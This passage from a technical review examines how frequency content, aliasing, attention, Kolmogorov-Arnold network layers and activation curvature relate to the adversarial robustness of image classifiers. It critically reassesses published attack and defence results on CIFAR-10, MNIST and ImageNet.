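A small sum also makes the classifier more robust to perturbations that change each Fourier coefficient of the image by at most $\varepsilon$. As in the earlier calculation for pixels, such a perturbation can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1$. The trained network therefore tolerates as large an $\varepsilon$ on all its training examples as any linear classifier could.

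For example, suppose two training images are negatives of each other, and each consists of a broad wave of strength 0.8 and a fine wave of strength 0.6. A fully connected linear network weights the waves in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, while the two-layer convolutional network uses only the broad wave.

| Network | $\ell_2$ boundary distance | Largest tolerated change per frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.00 | 0.71 |
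| Convolutional | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The convolutional network is more robust to the Fourier-bounded attack and less robust to the ordinary $\ell_2$ attack. The network would rely on the high-frequency wave instead if that wave were stronger, so the theorem predicts reliance on few frequencies but not whether they will be high or low.

The limit on Fourier coefficients also differs greatly from the usual limits. In one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, changing a single pixel spreads the change over all 1,024 frequencies, while a uniform shift changes only one. At a limit of 8/255 per frequency, an attacker could turn one pixel from black to white but brighten the whole image by only a quarter of a brightness step.

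On artificial data, Faghri and colleagues found that a two-layer linear convolutional network approached the maximum, though slowly. Deep networks are not guaranteed to do so. Faghri and colleagues also ran the Fourier-bounded attack on leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and accuracy was almost zero at a limit of 20/255.

### Small kernels and high frequencies

Practical networks use kernels that are only a few pixels wide. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argued that this pushes both the learned weights and the adversarial perturbations towards high frequencies. Their reasoning starts from the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which implies that a filter confined to a few pixels must respond to a broad range of frequencies.

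A kernel with a broad frequency response can still favor low frequencies. For example, the three-pixel kernel $(1, 2, 1)/4$ leaves uniform brightness unchanged and completely removes a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. Stacking several such layers concentrates the response further at low frequencies.

The proof in the 2020 paper also relies on a false inequality, which states that the low-frequency share of a combined filter's energy is at most the product of the layers' shares. A kernel with a single nonzero weight spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so the lowest quarter of the frequencies holds a quarter of the energy. Two such kernels combine into another kernel with a single nonzero weight, so the share is still a quarter, whereas the inequality would limit it to a sixteenth. The evidence that kernel size has an effect therefore comes from the experiments, not the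 proof.

The experiments in the published version of *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) are fairly convincing. They compared three kinds of small network: convolutional networks with local kernels, convolutional networks with kernels as wide as the image, and locally connected networks, which process small patches but learn separate weights for each position. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the networks with local kernels had the highest-frequency weights and perturbations. The pattern was different on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where fine detail carries little useful information. The effect therefore requires a network that processes small patches with the same weights at every position, and images in which fine detail helps with classification.

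On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the high-frequency share of the weights' energy fell as the kernel width increased from 3 to 32 pixels. The effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

In another experiment, researchers hid a class-specific pattern in every training and test image, so that a network could classify the image correctly by detecting the pattern. They placed the pattern in a low, middle or high frequency band and adjusted its strength for each band. The table shows the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers.

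| Network | No pattern | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local kernels | 42.5% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Full-width kernels | 40.1% | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

A full-width kernel can act as a local one if most of its weights are zero, so the large gap in the high band comes from training rather than from a limit on what the networks can represent. The gap was much smaller with one hidden layer, where the figures were 53.6% for local kernels and 41.4% for full-width ones.

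These design differences made no measurable difference to robust accuracy. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs, with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. The attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on every network. Because nearly every attack succeeded, the test can't rank the designs, and some may have had decision boundaries farther from the inputs than others. But a wider kernel doesn't protect a network against attacks of the usual size.

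### How downsampling turns fine patterns into broad ones

Most convolutional networks progressively shrink their feature maps, the grids of values that each layer passes to the next. They commonly do this with stride-two convolutions, which compute an output only at every second position, or with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block.

Discarding samples can change a pattern's frequency. Take a row of eight pixels that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. Keeping every second pixel leaves four values of $+1$, so the finest possible pattern has become uniform brightness. Similarly, a wave with three cycles across the row becomes identical to a wave with one cycle:

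| Wave | All eight pixels | Every second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Three cycles | 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |

This effect is called aliasing. By the sampling theorem, the remaining samples can represent a wave correctly only if there are more than two of them per cycle. The standard remedy is to remove frequencies too high to meet this condition before discarding samples. The kernel $(1, 2, 1)/4$ only partly achieves this, cutting the three-cycle wave to 15% of its strength and the one-cycle wave to 85%. An ideal filter would remove the three-cycle wave completely and leave the one-cycle wave unchanged.

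An attacker can exploit aliasing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, demonstrated this on a simple system that computes the horizontal brightness gradient of an image and then downsamples it. A fine pattern of strength 16/255, barely visible in the image, drastically changed the output. The attacker chose the pattern to change the samples that downsampling keeps, and could use the discarded samples to hide it.

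### Does aliasing accompany vulnerability?

*Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) measures aliasing by downsampling each feature map twice, once as the network does it and once after removing the frequencies that would alias, and taking the total difference between the two results in Fourier space. In a group of CIFAR-10 WideResNets, the correlation between aliasing and accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from −0.77 to −0.97, depending on the downsampling step.

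These correlations come mainly from the contrast between adversarially trained networks and ordinary ones. All but two of the WideResNets were adversarially trained, and the other two had no robust accuracy. Those two still differed noticeably from each other in aliasing, so aliasing did not track robustness among ordinary networks. Because the measure sums absolute differences, halving every value in a feature map would also halve the measured aliasing without changing the shape of the pattern.

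Measurements made during training give somewhat better evidence. Networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which they still resist FGSM but suddenly lose all their accuracy under PGD. Grabinski and colleagues found that aliasing jumped at the same time, after roughly 70 epochs for a WideResNet and 180 for a smaller ResNet. AutoAttack perturbations also moved to higher frequencies. In five training runs, a rise of about a third in aliasing identified the right point to stop training. Aliasing is therefore a useful warning sign, but the rise in aliasing and the loss of accuracy could both result from the network learning to defeat a one-step attack.

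### What anti-aliasing adds to robust accuracy

*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) tested this more directly by removing the aliasing. It replaced the downsampling steps with one that takes the Fourier transform of a feature map, cuts out the frequencies that would alias, and transforms the rest back. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this barely helped. Accuracy under PGD rose from 7.2% to 10.0% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of only 1/255, and from 6.7% to 11.3% at the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5.

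With FGSM training, the same change had a large effect. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Downsampling, with FGSM training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28×10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Standard, with early stopping | 3.76% | 28.54% |
| Blurring first | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Alias-free | 36.69% | 38.37% |

On CIFAR-10, alias-free downsampling prevented catastrophic overfitting, whereas blurring, which removes only part of the aliasing, did not. On CIFAR-100, where none of the networks overfitted in this way, the gain was much smaller, from 11.1% to 15.4%. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from stabilizing the faster form of adversarial training, which took 34.5 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 115.4 seconds for training on PGD examples.

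On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with alias-free downsampling and FGSM training was 27.3% accurate under PGD at 4/255. An earlier FGSM-trained network reached 26.2%, and two networks trained with slower methods reached 29.2% and 35.0%.

*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) reports that cutting off the spectrum with an ideal filter still leaves artefacts known as spectral leakage. A modified version of the filter made networks more robust to common corruptions, but these are ordinary image defects, not perturbations that an attacker has optimised.

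Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba changed much more of the network. They also treated max pooling and the ReLU as sources of aliasing. The ReLU replaces the negative half of a wave with zeros, which creates higher frequencies. Their version enlarges the feature map before the ReLU, blurs it, and shrinks it afterwards. It also shifts the values so that at least 60% of them pass through the ReLU instead of becoming zero. The results below are for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

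| Defence | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.63% | 11.73% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| One blur of the input | 90.80% | 29.66% | 3.97% | 0.03% |
| Anti-aliasing throughout | 87.44% | 61.67% | 25.71% | 5.65% |
| Adversarial training | 83.58% | 74.66% | 63.85% | 42.08% |
| Adversarial training with anti-aliasing in two blocks | 82.95% | 74.20% | 62.63% | 39.50% |

Anti-aliasing greatly improved accuracy at 2/255, but most of the gain was gone at 8/255. Reduced aliasing probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Blurring the input once raised accuracy at 2/255 by 18 points, even though it only removes high frequencies from the input and doesn't make the later layers free of aliasing. The redesigned network blurs its feature maps many times and also has a different activation function, which may explain why it gained so much more from ordinary training than the network with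 alias-free downsampling did.

Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but raised it under $\ell_2$ attacks, which the training had not included. At the largest $\ell_2$ limit tested, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 22.3% to 38.3%. On TinyImageNet, quadrupling the $\ell_2$ limit lowered the combined network's accuracy only from 55.0% to 47.1%. This small drop could reflect real robustness, but it could also occur if the attack's gradients were of little use.

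Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that gradient masking isn't a concern because every part of their network is differentiable, but differentiable networks can mask gradients too, as the CIFAR-10 model with oversized logits did. The study tested only FGSM and PGD attacks, so AutoAttack might give lower figures.

Anti-aliasing also can't protect a network from low-frequency perturbations, because the filter lets them through. After FGSM training with alias-free downsampling, AutoAttack still succeeded on most images. Its perturbations affected the broad structure of the image, while those for the standard network consisted of fine patterns.

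### How attention treats frequencies

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. An attention layer then gives every patch a weighted average of information from all the patches, with larger weights for those it scores as more relevant. Averaging tends to suppress differences between neighbouring patches. For example, if the values alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ from patch to patch, equal weights average them to zero.

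However, attention doesn't remove fine detail within a patch. A single-pixel checkerboard looks the same in every 16-by-16 patch, so averaging over patches leaves its contribution unchanged. Whether the network responds to the checkerboard depends on the first layer, a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. This layer turns the checkerboard into a uniform signal across patches, which is another case of aliasing.

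Experiments support this role for the first layer. Ortega Caro and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 transformers with a ResNet-18 that they stopped training at a similar accuracy, about 80%. Perturbations for the transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet-18. Giving each patch position its own first-layer weights shifted the perturbations to even lower frequencies, while using smaller patches shifted them to higher ones. On ImageNet, they found that perturbations had the highest frequencies for purely convolutional networks, lower frequencies for networks that mix convolution and attention, and the lowest for transformers.

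The filtering tests in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* support the same conclusion. When a filter let through only the lowest frequencies, convolutional networks were about equally accurate on original and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, while transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the adversarial ones. With all frequencies included, PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of both kinds of network to 0%. The models were not matched for size, so attention may not be the only cause of the difference at low frequencies.

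### Transformers and phase

Besides its strength, each wave in an image has a phase, which is the position of its crests. Phases largely determine where edges and shapes appear. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review by Mondal and Jagtap (2026), describes experiments by Kim and colleagues in which attacks changed only the phases. Transformers lost much more accuracy than ResNets, even when the changes were imperceptible. Mondal and Jagtap attribute the difference to attention's emphasis on the global structure of an image.

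This weakness overlaps with sensitivity to low frequencies. Shifting the phase of a wave in an image is equivalent to adding another wave of the same frequency. If the original wave has amplitude $A$ and its phase shifts by an angle $\varphi$, the added wave has amplitude $2A\sin(\varphi/2)$. Low-frequency waves usually have the largest amplitudes in photographs, so small shifts in their phases can have large effects. For a wave of amplitude 0.3, a shift of 6 degrees changes some pixels by 8/255. A phase attack can therefore act much like an ordinary low-frequency perturbation, and its success doesn't show that transformers are easier to fool when the attacker can change the pixels freely.

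### Does a different frequency band make a network easier to attack?

The frequency band in which a network is vulnerable doesn't determine how large a perturbation must be to change the network's output label. Suppose we swap the low and high frequencies of every image, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did, and place the reverse swap in front of an existing network. The combined system gives each swapped image the same label as before. The swap preserves $\ell_2$ lengths, so every boundary distance also stays the same, apart from the effect of limits on pixel values. But perturbations that were high-frequency are now low-frequency, and vice versa. This changes how visible they are to people and, somewhat, how large they are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

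Ortega Caro and colleagues found that as a ResNet-18 trained, its adversarial perturbations moved from low to high frequencies and became smaller. This seems to favour a connection between the perturbations' frequency and their size. But the network was also becoming more accurate and learning to use finer detail, so the smaller perturbations may have had another cause.

Comparisons have not shown either convolutional networks or transformers to be consistently more robust. Early reports that transformers were more robust often compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues, whose work Mondal and Jagtap review, trained a ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size under the same conditions. Under strong gradient-based attacks such as PGD, the convolutional network did as well or better. The transformer was also harder to train adversarially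 and often needed a gradual start and careful data augmentation to avoid collapse. Mondal and Jagtap report a similar result from Mahmood and colleagues, who found that strong attacks reduced the accuracy of both kinds of network to almost zero.

Transformers classify some difficult natural images more accurately than convolutional networks do. In one comparison cited in the review, a transformer reached 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel, while a comparable convolutional network reached 6.5%. No attacker optimised these photographs against either network, so the result is weak evidence about distance to the decision boundary.

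The review also cites AutoAttack results of 59.8% for transformers and 16.7% for convolutional networks after adversarial training that took account of frequency. The gap is much larger than in the matched comparison, and Mondal and Jagtap warn that adversarial training can mask gradients in transformers because numbers inside the attention layers can become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Rescaling these numbers during training avoids the problem.

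The difference in frequencies matters when an attacker can't inspect the target network. Mahmood and colleagues found that perturbations made for convolutional networks often fail on transformers, and vice versa. Because a single perturbation rarely fooled both networks, combining them in one classifier improved its accuracy against attackers who could see only its outputs.

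## Do activations and layers built to fit high frequencies make attacks easier?

There is only weak evidence that Fourier features, cosine units and learnable splines make attacks easier. They let a network learn the high-frequency components of a function quickly, and an output that oscillates rapidly could cross the decision boundary close to many inputs. But several of the experiments used random noise or attacks that can fail when gradients are masked, and the results often conflict.

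A cosine unit computes $\cos(\omega\cdot x + b)$, where $\omega$ contains one weight for each pixel value. The larger the norm of $\omega$, the faster the output oscillates as $x$ changes. The output can oscillate rapidly without the unit responding to fine texture, as in the earlier example of average brightness.

### Fourier features and cosine units

Suppose a network must learn a wave with 50 cycles between $z=0$ and $z=1$. A ReLU network builds the wave from straight pieces, so it needs about 100 bends in the right places, and gradient descent creates them slowly. Fourier features replace $z$ with a list of values such as $\cos(2\pi kz)$ and $\sin(2\pi kz)$ for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The required wave is already among these inputs, so the network only has to give it a large weight. If the output is a weighted sum of these features and the data are evenly spread, gradient descent with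 a squared loss reduces the error at the same rate at every frequency.

Cosine networks can learn their frequencies as well. With two layers, the output is

$$\beta(x) = \sum_k a_k \cos(\omega_k\cdot x + b_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the amplitude of each wave. The amplitudes are crucial for robustness. If the score is a single wave, the boundary consists of parallel planes $\pi/\|\omega\|$ apart. When $\|\omega\| = 10$, no input can be more than 0.16 from the boundary. But if a small ripple is added to a broad trend, as in

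$$F(z) = z + 0.1\cos(100z),$$

the score can equal zero only near $z=0$, so distant inputs are as safe as they were from the shallow sine-shaped boundary discussed earlier. With a ripple of amplitude 2, the boundary would be within about 0.02 of an input at $z=1$.

The small ripple can still mislead an attacker. The slope of $F$ is $1 - 10\sin(100z)$, which is negative at about 47% of points. At those points, an attacker who follows the gradient to lower the score moves away from the boundary. The dips are 0.063 apart, and an attack that takes much smaller steps gets stuck in the nearest one. A high-frequency component can thus make a network look more robust under PGD without moving the boundary farther away.

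### A score for spectral bias

Kiessling and Thor proposed a computable measure of spectral bias in 2022. It starts from the difference between the target function and the network's output, and splits this error into low and high function frequencies. The dividing line is the frequency at which half of the target's variance lies on each side. If $E_{\text{low}}$ and $E_{\text{high}}$ are the error energies in the two halves, divided by the target's total variance, the score is

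$$\frac{E_{\text{high}} - E_{\text{low}}}{E_{\text{high}} + E_{\text{low}}}.$$

A network that has learned only the target's average has an error of 0.5 in each half, so its score is 0. If it then fits the low half almost perfectly, leaving an error of 0.005, the score rises to 0.98. Once the high half has the same small error, the score returns to 0. A score near 0 therefore means that the two halves have similar errors, whether large or small.

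Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used this score to compare two ways of training cosine networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, adjusts the weights using small batches of data. Adaptive random Fourier features (ARFF) tries random changes to the frequencies $\omega_k$, solves directly for the best amplitudes, and favours frequencies with large amplitudes. The aim is to sample each frequency in proportion to its strength in the target function.

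On a one-dimensional function with a very steep step and fine ripples, the SGD network's score stayed close to 1 during 10,000 passes through the data, while the ARFF network reached a score of about 0. Both networks had 1,024 cosine units, so cosines alone did not remove spectral bias; SGD still had to find the right frequencies.

### Cosine networks under random noise

The same study then compared the two training methods on MNIST. For each method, it trained ten networks, one to recognise each digit, and labelled an image according to the network with the highest output. The two sets of networks had the same accuracy on clean images. Kammonen and colleagues then added Gaussian noise of increasing strength in three experiments:

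| Experiment | Pixels with noise | Choice of when to stop training | More accurate under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 784 | Not tuned to noise | ARFF |
| 2 | All 784 | Not tuned to noise | SGD |
| 3 | All 784 | Best accuracy on noisy validation images | ARFF |

The best stopping point in the third experiment differed for each noise level, so the advantage depends on knowing roughly how strong the noise will be. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10.

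The noise is not chosen to fool the network, although Kammonen and colleagues call it a black-box adversarial attack. If the boundary near a 784-pixel image is flat, random noise typically has to be about 28 times as long as the shortest perturbation that crosses it. The experiments therefore give little information about the distance to the boundary. Kammonen and colleagues leave stronger tests, such as Square Attack, to future work.

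Noise suppresses high function frequencies, as in randomised smoothing, and this may help explain why the ranking changed between the first two experiments. If a cosine unit's weights are spread evenly and noise on every pixel leaves only about 1% of its average response, the same noise on 50 of the 784 pixels leaves about 75%. Noise on every pixel would therefore do most harm to a network that relies on high frequencies. This doesn't explain why ARFF did better under sparse noise, and the study computed the spectral-bias score only for the one-dimensional function, not for the digit classifiers.

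A Leiden University thesis by Westerbeek addresses the question more directly by testing whether ordering a classifier's Fourier features by frequency improves robustness to FGSM and PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both attacks follow the gradient, which is a drawback when testing a model built from waves. A convincing test would also include gradient-free attacks, as AutoAttack does.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

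Researchers have tested Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), introduced in 2024, more extensively against attacks. KANs are named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. For example, the product $xy$ equals $\tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$, which needs only sums, differences and squares.

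In an ordinary fully connected network, each connection multiplies its input by a number. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learnable curve $\phi$, and each unit adds up the results:

$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{ji}(x_i), \qquad \phi(x) = \frac{w\,x}{1+e^{-x}} + \sum_m c_m B_m(x).$$

The functions $B_m$ are B-splines, smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces. Each bump is nonzero only over a few neighbouring grid intervals, so changing its coefficient $c_m$ alters the curve only there. With cubic pieces on a grid from −1 to 1, five intervals of width 0.4 give each curve eight bumps, and 50 intervals of width 0.04 give it 53. A finer grid can therefore represent faster oscillations.

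Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressiveness and Spectral Bias of KANs*, explain why KANs have weaker spectral bias. Gradient descent reduces some components of the error faster than others. For a single KAN layer with a squared loss, they prove that the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest is at most a constant times the number of inputs, however fine the grid. The proof excludes a few redundant directions, such as moving a constant from one curve to another, which leaves the output unchanged. In a two-layer ReLU network, the ratio grows with the fourth power of the width. The theorem doesn't cover deep KANs, and for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the bound still allows large differences in speed.

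They also repeated the experiment in which Rahaman and colleagues trained networks on a sum of ten sine waves. Sufficiently large KANs learned all ten at nearly the same rate within 8,000 steps, while ReLU networks still had trouble with the highest frequencies after 80,000. KANs fitted rough random functions better than ordinary networks did, but smooth ones worse. They were also more likely to overfit, although training on ten times as much data reduced the overfitting. A classifier that fits wrong labels or accidental details in this way could place its decision boundaries close to ordinary images.

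*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Alter, Lapid and Sipper, 2024) suggests the opposite. They argue that a KAN spreads a complicated function over many simple curves, none of which has to be steep, so its boundary may be smoother and its Lipschitz constant lower. But small slopes can add up. A unit that adds 784 curves, each with a slope of 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 28 in the $\ell_2$ norm, so only experiments can settle the question.

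### Attacks on KANs with spline curves

Alter and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks that had similar numbers of parameters. The table shows the accuracy of their largest networks after ordinary training. The $\ell_\infty$ limit was 32/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The NES attack estimates the gradient from the network's outputs.

| Data and network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | NES | AutoAttack |
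|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected KAN | 94.54% | 37.83% | 1.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, ordinary fully connected | 97.47% | 9.57% | 4.78% | 5.25% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, convolutional KAN | 99.52% | 84.72% | 31.28% | 58.92% | 18.89% |
| MNIST, ordinary convolutional | 99.49% | 55.87% | 0.01% | 5.45% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional KAN | 82.82% | 0.85% | 0.00% | 1.98% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary convolutional | 79.26% | 1.94% | 0.00% | 2.38% | 0.00% |

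The fully connected KAN did much better under FGSM, but this advantage disappeared under stronger attacks. All nine fully connected KANs scored 0.00% under AutoAttack, and no ordinary fully connected network exceeded 0.90%. NES did more damage than PGD to the large KAN, even though PGD used the exact gradient. That can be a sign of gradient masking, since NES samples points some distance away and can average over small ripples. However, NES ran for 300 steps and PGD for 40, so the extra steps may be the reason.

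The convolutional results on MNIST are better evidence in favour of KANs. The advantage held under AutoAttack. But the curves take up many parameters, so the large KAN had fewer channels in most layers than the ordinary network. This difference in width may partly explain the advantage. The advantage didn't carry over to CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack fooled every network on every image.

Adversarial training produced a clearer difference on CIFAR-10. The largest convolutional KAN was 35.56% accurate under PGD and the ordinary network 25.02%, though their clean accuracies were almost equal at 66.60% and 66.42%. The KAN also did better under Square Attack, with 52.38% against 45.23%, so gradient masking alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But Alter and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for these networks, and both were far less robust than typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10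 models.

Changing the grid size of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) tests the effect of function frequency more directly. Dong, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KAN) for Time Series Classification and Robust Analysis*, attacked classifiers on 128 collections of time series, such as sensor readings. KANs withstood PGD better than ordinary networks, which the researchers attributed to lower Lipschitz constants. KANs with a grid size of 50 had larger Lipschitz constants than those with a grid size of 1, but PGD succeeded no more often against the finer grid on 104 of the 128 collections.

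Dong and colleagues suggest that the steep splines dominate the gradient on the fine grid and may point PGD in the wrong direction. That would be gradient masking, but the experiment can't confirm it because PGD was the only attack used. It also can't show whether the boundary was farther from the data or just harder to find.

### KANs built from waves

Researchers have also replaced the splines with other functions. A Fourier KAN uses curves of the form

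$$\phi(x) = \sum_k \left(a_k\cos kx + b_k\sin kx\right),$$

which makes it a particularly relevant test of high function frequencies. Djosic and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary network with four KANs on MNIST, including a Fourier version and one based on Chebyshev polynomials, which also oscillate. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, summarise the results. The ordinary network was the most robust to random noise and FGSM, while the Fourier and Chebyshev versions lost much of their accuracy under noise. Under PGD, however, these two KANs did best and the ordinary network was among the worst.

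A network that random noise easily disrupts is unlikely to have a decision boundary unusually far from its inputs. Gradient masking may explain the PGD result, since ripples in the output can trap or misdirect an attack that takes small steps. The comparison didn't include a gradient-free attack, which could have tested this explanation.

*Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. In its plots of the loss around adversarial images, the Fourier KAN had the steepest surface of the variants shown. Seven gradient-based attacks with a limit of 32/255 still each fooled it on at least 99.8% of MNIST images. Most of these attacks combine gradients from several steps or nearby points, which could help them get past ripples in the loss that stop plain PGD.

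The study also tested perturbations made for one network on another. Masked gradients in the target can't stop such an attack, because the attacker never uses the target's gradients. The study made these perturbations with a version of repeated FGSM that adds momentum, and the table shows how often they succeeded. The two source networks are KANs whose curves consist of bell-shaped bumps.

| Data and source of the perturbations | Fourier KAN fooled | Ordinary network fooled |
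|---|---|---|
| MNIST, RBF-KAN | 57% | 12% |
| MNIST, Fast-KAN | 58% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, RBF-KAN | 69% | 66% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Fast-KAN | 43% | 28% |

On MNIST, the Fourier KAN was much easier to fool with perturbations designed for other models, which fits its poor performance under random noise in the other study. A Chebyshev KAN was fooled only 12% and 7% of the time, so easy transfer between KANs doesn't by itself explain the result. On Fashion-MNIST, the Fourier KAN's disadvantage was smaller and, for perturbations from one source, almost absent. These results make it unlikely that the Fourier KAN's decision boundary is far from the inputs on MNIST, but they don't measure how much of its vulnerability comes from high frequencies.

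In other comparisons, the results depend on the rest of the network's design. Ostanin and colleagues found a KAN more vulnerable than an ordinary network on MNIST. According to the same summary by Meymani and Razavi-Far, Ibrahum and colleagues found that on traffic signs, a standard KAN was generally less robust than its ordinary counterpart, but a KAN that mixes information between image patches was generally more robust than the equivalent ordinary design.

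### The August 2026 benchmark

*KAN-Robust-Bench* tests three larger image classifiers that contain KAN layers. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10, with PGD limited to 50 steps and a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, PGD | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-Mixers | 76.17% | 7.60% | 74.42% | 41.38% |
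| KANICE | 85.09% | 6.31% | 84.55% | 37.99% |
| PoolKANNeXt | 85.82% | 2.36% | 85.27% | 54.61% |

The training method makes a much larger difference than the choice among these three designs. The benchmark has no ordinary networks for comparison and doesn't use AutoAttack, so it can't show whether KAN layers help or harm robustness.

One result suggests that some of the benchmark's attacks were failing. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, and the benchmark lists no size limit for it, so it should eventually fool any classifier. Yet an ordinarily trained KAN-Mixers network on SVHN kept 72.09% accuracy under this attack, compared with 24.89% under PGD at 8/255. Masked gradients or poor attack settings could be responsible.

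The certified results are also doubtful. The benchmark applies randomised smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 64 noisy copies, and reports average certified radii between 0.46 and 1.18. Even if all 64 copies receive the same label, we can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that the share $p$ of all possible noisy copies with that label is at least about 0.90. That gives a radius of 0.32, so 64 samples can't support the published averages.

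In *Training and Verifying robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Heiderich, Schumacher and Huber also found that KANs, like ordinary networks, are vulnerable on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their method, GloroKAN, uses the known shape of the splines to estimate the network's steepness near each image and limits it during training. GloroKAN did almost as well as adversarial training. The benefit comes from restraining the splines, so KANs trained without this restraint don't have it.

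### How sharply should an activation bend?

An activation function can also affect how easily a network represents rapid changes. In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed smooth adversarial training, which replaces the ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with functions that bend gradually. They reported better robustness and attributed it to more useful gradients when generating the training attacks. Near a ReLU's corner, the gradient on one side can be a poor guide to how the function changes on the other.

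More smoothness isn't always better, though. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation bends, using three related functions, each with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$. Multiplying the slope of one function by $x$ gives the next.

| Function | Formula | Largest second derivative | $\alpha$ needed for a value of 7 |
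|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{\alpha x})$ | $\alpha/4$ | 28 |
| Swish | $\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$ | $\alpha/2$ | 14 |
| Second-order version | $x$ times the slope of Swish | $\alpha$ | 7 |

With $\alpha = 14$, Swish turns an input of 0.1 into 0.080 and an input of −0.1 into −0.020. Its outputs at 1 and −1 are practically identical to the ReLU's. With $\alpha = 1$, the outputs at 0.1 and −0.1 are 0.052 and −0.048, so the function is nearly a straight line around zero.

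The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each function, for every integer $\alpha$ from 1 to 50. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. For all three functions, robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. When accuracy was plotted against this derivative, the three curves nearly coincided below about 15. The peak was in the same range for a larger network, CIFAR-100 and two other adversarial training methods.

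Some of the results for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Swish, $\alpha=1$ | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Swish, $\alpha=14$ | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Each setting had only one trained network, so small differences between neighbouring values could be due to chance. The broad peak is more convincing because it appeared across many settings. The largest second derivative can't be the only factor that matters, because ELU and GELU have similar values but their robust accuracies differ by more than eight points.

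The range from 4 to 10 also depends on the scale of the values that enter the activation. In each of the three families, changing $\alpha$ is equivalent to multiplying the input by $\alpha$ and dividing the output by $\alpha$. Rescaling the weights before and after the activation can cancel this change, so the network can represent the same functions for every $\alpha$. The peak must therefore come from training, and a network with a different starting scale or normalisation could have its peak at a different $\alpha$.

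### Curvature in the weights is not curvature of the boundary

Yu and colleagues explain the peak through the curvature of the loss as the weights change. For one hidden layer, a squared loss and a single output $f$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is

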